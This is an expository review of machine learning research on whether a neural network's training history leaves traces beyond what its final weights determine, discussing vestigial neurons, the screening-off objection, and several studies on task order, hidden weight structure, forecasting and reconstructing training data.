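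In one of Saphra's own projects, text classifiers trained from different random seeds fell into clusters that generalised differently. She and her coauthors could not tell from the final models alone whether the clusters were separate end points of training or whether one was an earlier stage on the way to the other. Checkpoints saved during training showed that models near the centre of a cluster became more strongly tied to it over time, although some models moved to the better cluster.

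### What the comparison with evolution supports

Saphra takes the idea of leftovers from biology, but she grants that gradient descent is not literally evolution. Evolution works on populations whose members vary and reproduce, while gradient descent adjusts one set of weights to lower the loss. We therefore can't infer the number of vestigial neurons in a network from the number of vestigial organs in animals. The comparison supports only the weaker claim that a process that modifies existing structures can leave some in place after they stop being useful.

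The mathematics of gradient descent is a better reason to expect this in networks. Suppose a neuron has incoming weights $w$ and a single outgoing weight $v$. When the neuron is active on an input $x$, the gradient for its incoming weights is

$$\nabla_w \ell = e\,v\,x$$

where $e$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the network's output. If $v$ falls to zero and stays there, the incoming weights get no gradient, so the neuron goes on responding to the same inputs although nothing uses its response. Many training programs also shrink all weights slightly at every step, which would slowly erase such a neuron. At 0.01% per step, the weights take about 6,900 steps to halve. How long a leftover lasts therefore depends on the training settings.

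### Selective neurons and syntactic attention

In a Quanta Magazine interview, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), Saphra suggested that neurons in image classifiers that respond strongly to only one class may be leftovers. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, had tested whether networks need such neurons by adding a term to the training loss that discouraged them. This raised test accuracy by over 2% for a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet. For a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, they could cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without lowering accuracy, but removing nearly all of it lowered accuracy by about 2%. When they encouraged selectivity instead, accuracy fell in every network.

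These results show that a network can learn the task with neurons that are much less selective. An ordinary network may still use its selective neurons, because the altered networks may have learned a different solution. To call the selective neurons vestigial, researchers would also have to show that these neurons mattered early in training but not later.

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023), which Saphra also co-wrote, reports a more detailed test. It examines attention heads in BERT that focus on the words grammatically related to a given word, such as the adjective that modifies a noun. This pattern appeared abruptly during a steep drop in the loss between training steps 20,000 and 30,000, and the models' scores on a grammar test jumped soon afterwards.

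The researchers then added a term to the loss that penalised the pattern. When they applied the penalty throughout training, the jump in grammar did not occur. When they applied it for only the first 3,000 steps, the model was better than an ordinary one at step 100,000, though the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. Rewarding the pattern throughout training improved the model early on but made it worse later.

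Syntactic attention is therefore probably not a leftover in these models. The experiment also showed that learning the pattern very early interferes with other useful strategies, which researchers could not have discovered from the final model alone. But the experiment doesn't settle whether grammar depends on the pattern's history or on its presence. A model penalised throughout training also lacks the pattern at the end, so its poor grammar may simply result from that absence. Researchers could separate the two explanations by letting the pattern form and suppressing it only after the model has learned grammar.

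### The screening-off objection

A critic of the historical approach can reply that a model's final weights fix everything it computes. Two networks with the same design and the same weights produce the same representations and outputs for every input, however they were trained. If $\theta$ stands for the weights, $H$ for the training history and $B$ for the model's behaviour, then

$$P(B \mid \theta, H) = P(B \mid \theta)$$

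If you know the weights $\theta$, learning the training history $H$ tells you nothing more about the network's behaviour. In probability terms, the weights screen off the history from the behaviour. For example, the small truck-and-car network gives the truck a score of 0.5 after its first update, and it would give the same score if someone had typed in those weights by hand.

The objection is correct about what a model computes, and it also weakens part of Saphra's argument. The present weights determine whether a neuron affects the output. Saphra doubts the available tests for this, and better tests on the finished model could remove her doubts. But no test of present function can distinguish a vestige, which once had a function, from a side effect, which never did, because neither has one now.

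Defenders of the historical approach can answer that they want to know why a structure exists, which is a different question from what it does. Saphra says in the interview that understanding why a model works as it does is important for predicting its future behavior.

The critic can extend the objection to prediction, at least for further training. The next update depends only on the current weights, the next batch and whatever the optimiser has stored. The stored values can matter even when the weights are identical. Many optimisers keep a velocity, a running record of recent updates. Suppose two runs reach the weight 1 with velocities of 0.1 and −0.1, the gradient there is zero, and the optimiser keeps 90% of the velocity at each step. The next step takes one run to 1.09 and the other to 0.91. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning Part II* (2026) makes the same point with a simple system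 in which only a stored value differs. In its equations, raising that value from 0 to 1 quadruples the cost of making the same change to one parameter.

Once the weights and the optimiser's state are known, the history therefore adds nothing to predictions of future learning either. But in practice nobody can tell what millions of weights imply by looking at them, so researchers rely on measurements such as accuracy, loss or the similarity of two representations. The history may supply information that these measurements miss, and four studies from 2026 help to show how often it does.

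### The same digits in a different order

Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained pairs of small image classifiers on handwritten digits. Both networks in a pair started from the same weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned 5 to 9 first. Both then trained on all ten digits, with identical batches in the same order.

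To compare representations, Mutlu used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which checks whether two networks treat the same inputs as similar to each other. Like the inner product of two representations, it doesn't depend on the order of the neurons. The history score is one minus the average CKA of two layers:

$$H_{\text{repr}} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{conv2}} + \mathrm{CKA}_{\text{fc1}}}{2}$$

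A score of zero means no difference as measured by CKA. Mutlu counted a pair as matched in behaviour if both networks were at least 97% accurate and their accuracies differed by at most 0.2 percentage points. Of the 20 pairs, 16 met this standard within 10,000 updates of joint training.

| Comparison | Pairs | Test images on which the two networks disagreed | History score |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the pairs first matched | 16 | 3.1% | 0.139 |
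| All pairs after 10,000 updates | 20 | 2.7% | 0.153 |
| A separate set of runs after 50,000 updates | 5 | 2.9% | 0.190 |
| Upright and rotated digits, when first matched | 5 | 3.2% | 0.162 |

In the last comparison, the early tasks were upright and rotated versions of all ten digits, so the effect doesn't depend on learning different classes at different times. The difference didn't fade in the long runs, though five pairs are too few to show that it grew. The difference had little effect on how much information the layers held. When Mutlu trained new linear classifiers on one of the layers with 500 examples per digit, their accuracy differed by 0.09 percentage points on average.

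This is good evidence that similar accuracy doesn't imply similar representations, even after long training on the same data. It doesn't contradict the screening-off objection, because the two networks differ in their weights and in some of their answers. Each network misclassified about 1.5% of the test images after 10,000 updates, so a disagreement of 2.7% suggests that they mostly made different mistakes.

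It is less clear that the order of the tasks caused the difference, because Mutlu didn't compare pairs that had learned the tasks in the same order but with differently shuffled batches. If such pairs also scored near 0.15, the score would show that the networks had trained differently, but not which difference mattered.

*Lost but not erased* (Plantinga, Moore and colleagues, 2026) included a control of this kind for speech recognition models with 109 million weights, compared with about 420,000 in Mutlu's networks. Models trained on German for 8,400 updates and then on French eventually predicted French text from speech with 93.6% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for models trained only on French. Yet their first four layers were still more similar to those of a German model than the layers of a French-only model were.

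The control models had started with English instead of German. On a scale where French-only models score zero, the trace of German averaged 8.3% in the German-first models and 6.3% in the English-first ones, with overlapping margins of error. Similarity alone therefore couldn't identify the first language. Training the models on German distinguished them better, as the German-first models reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer updates than French-only models and 12.8% fewer than English-first models. This advantage was smallest after the researchers swapped the early layers between the German-first and French-only models, which suggests that the useful traces were mostly in those layers.

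### Memory that doesn't affect the output

A model that multiplies its input by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$ can have a past that its outputs don't reveal. The weights $(2, 2)$ and $(4, 1)$ both multiply the input by 4. But if $g$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the product, gradient descent changes the product at the rate

$$-g\,(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$$

This is $-8g$ for the first pair of weights and $-17g$ for the second, so two models that behave identically learn at different speeds.

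In *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*, Ger and Barak (2026) worked out the same effect for a simple kind of recurrent network, in which the activations at each moment depend on those just before. The weights of their networks consist of four lists of numbers. The ten inner products among these lists, which they call overlaps, are enough to describe how a network learns. In a linear network, four overlaps determine the output and the loss. The other six are invisible, meaning that they don't affect the loss. Two networks that differed only in invisible overlaps gave the same outputs, even when the researchers added noise to the inputs, but the networks diverged once training resumed.

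Invisible structure doesn't always preserve a record of past training. In the model with two weights, gradient descent in very small steps keeps $w_1^2 - w_2^2$ constant. If the model starts at $(2, 2)$, learns a different positive product and then relearns 4, it must return to $(2, 2)$, with no trace of the other product. When Ger and Barak trained a linear network on one task, then another, then the first again, all ten overlaps also returned to their earlier values. Adding noise to the training targets broke this constraint, and so did using the Adam optimiser.

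Nonlinear networks retained traces of their earlier training more readily. Ger and Barak simulated ten pairs of twin networks, with both twins in a pair starting from the same point. They trained one twin to remember the sign of the latest input pulse and the other to add up its input over time, then trained both to imitate the same third network. They tested whether a classifier could identify each network's first task from the overlaps. With a little noise added to the overlaps, the classifier succeeded using the invisible ones but did no better than chance using the visible ones. Without the noise, it succeeded using either kind, because training had left tiny differences in the visible overlaps.

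The experiment clearly shows that weights can carry a memory without affecting present behaviour, but that memory is not in the representations. The visible overlaps also determine the network's activity, so comparing the twins' activations with a measure like CKA would reveal almost nothing. The setting is very simple. The simulations used equations for the overlaps, not full networks, and those equations assume that the weights follow a bell curve. The classifier only had to distinguish two known histories, and it had learned from labelled examples of each.

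### Forecasting from the past and from the present

In *When does a network's training history predict its future learning*, Hofmann and Mäder (2026) test whether a record of a network's past training helps to predict its further learning. They trained small networks on twelve short tasks, which were repetitive, varied or in conflict with what came later, and then on a task common to all the networks. At four checkpoints during the common task, they trained a copy of the network on a new task for 100 updates and recorded how much its loss fell.

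One forecasting model predicted this fall from 748 measurements of the checkpoint, including its losses, weight sizes and gradients. A second model used the same measurements plus a compact summary of the training history. Of the 42 histories, 24 were used to fit the forecasting models, six to choose their settings and six to test them. The remaining six helped check the measurement itself.

Adding the history increased the error by 21.4%. The 90% interval ran from a 91.9% increase to an 8.1% reduction, so even its most favorable end fell short of the 10% reduction the researchers had decided in advance to require. This is weak evidence that history is useless, because there were only six test histories and the history models showed signs of overfitting. Hofmann and Mäder estimate that detecting a 10% improvement reliably would take at least 195 test histories. A simpler summary of the history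 increased the error by only 0.9%.

They also checked whether 100 training updates could reveal hidden differences at all. They rescaled some neurons' incoming and outgoing weights without changing what the network computed, for example by replacing $(2, 2)$ with $(4, 1)$. The first version fell short of the check's threshold, but a revised version with stronger rescaling passed.

Their other study used 1,560 training runs and predicted a more distant target, the error at the end of a run of up to 240 epochs (passes through the data). After 12 epochs, a model that used the run's history predicted the final error 30.3% more accurately than assuming that the current validation error would stay the same, and 13.1% more accurately than a model that used other current measurements. Its advantage over assuming no change fell to 20.9% after 24 epochs and 0.8% after 48.

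Hofmann and Mäder conclude that history helps only while the current state gives little information about the target, though they reached this interpretation after seeing the results. They represent the current state with a set of measurements, and in the simplest comparison with a single number. The early advantage of using history is therefore compatible with the screening-off objection. It shows that a run's record can make up for crude measurements of the current state, but better measurements might make the record unnecessary. Hofmann and Mäder make no claim about large models, for which good measurements and full records are harder to obtain.

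### Reading the past from the weights

If the weights carry traces of training, researchers might be able to recover the history from the finished model. *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (2022) introduced a method for recovering training examples. It relies on a theorem about certain classifiers with two classes. If training continues for long enough, their weights approach, up to scale, a weighted sum of gradients from the training examples:

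$$\theta = \sum_i \lambda_i\, y_i\, \nabla_\theta \Phi(\theta; x_i), \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

Here $\Phi$ is the network's output, $y_i$ is the label of example $i$, either 1 or −1, and $\lambda_i$ is that example's coefficient in the sum. The method searches for inputs that satisfy the equation. It recovered a substantial part of some networks' training data, so a network's weights can hold detailed information about individual examples.

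However, the equation doesn't have a unique solution. Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025) proved this for two-layer networks in *No Prior, No Leakage*. Suppose the example $(2, 1)$ appears in the sum with $\lambda = 1$. Replacing it with $(2.5, 1)$ and $(1.5, 1)$, each with $\lambda = 0.5$, gives the same sum, as long as both new examples have the same label as the original and activate the same neurons. Repeating such replacements gives infinitely many candidate datasets. If the true examples don't vary in every direction, some candidates can be arbitrarily far from the true dataset.

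The method therefore needs outside knowledge, such as the range of values pixels can take. In Refael and colleagues' experiments, the reconstructions got worse as this knowledge became weaker. Their proof covers only the conditions this method uses, so other information in the weights might narrow the range of possible reconstructions. But even a perfect list of training examples would not show which ones shaped a particular neuron, or when.

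There is some evidence that models also retain the order of their training. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B in six stages, each with facts about a different group of people identified by made-up names. A linear probe on the model's activations could distinguish first-stage names from last-stage names with about 90% accuracy, including names it had not seen. After 30 more epochs on all the data mixed together, accuracy was still about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

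The researchers had to train the probe on names whose stage they already knew, which nobody can supply for a model with an unknown history. A name's position on the probe's scale is also ambiguous, because it could reflect either more recent training or more of it. When the researchers trained the model on an early stage again, the names from that stage moved to the "most recent" end of the scale. Training on one stage for 15 epochs instead of five moved its names in the same direction.
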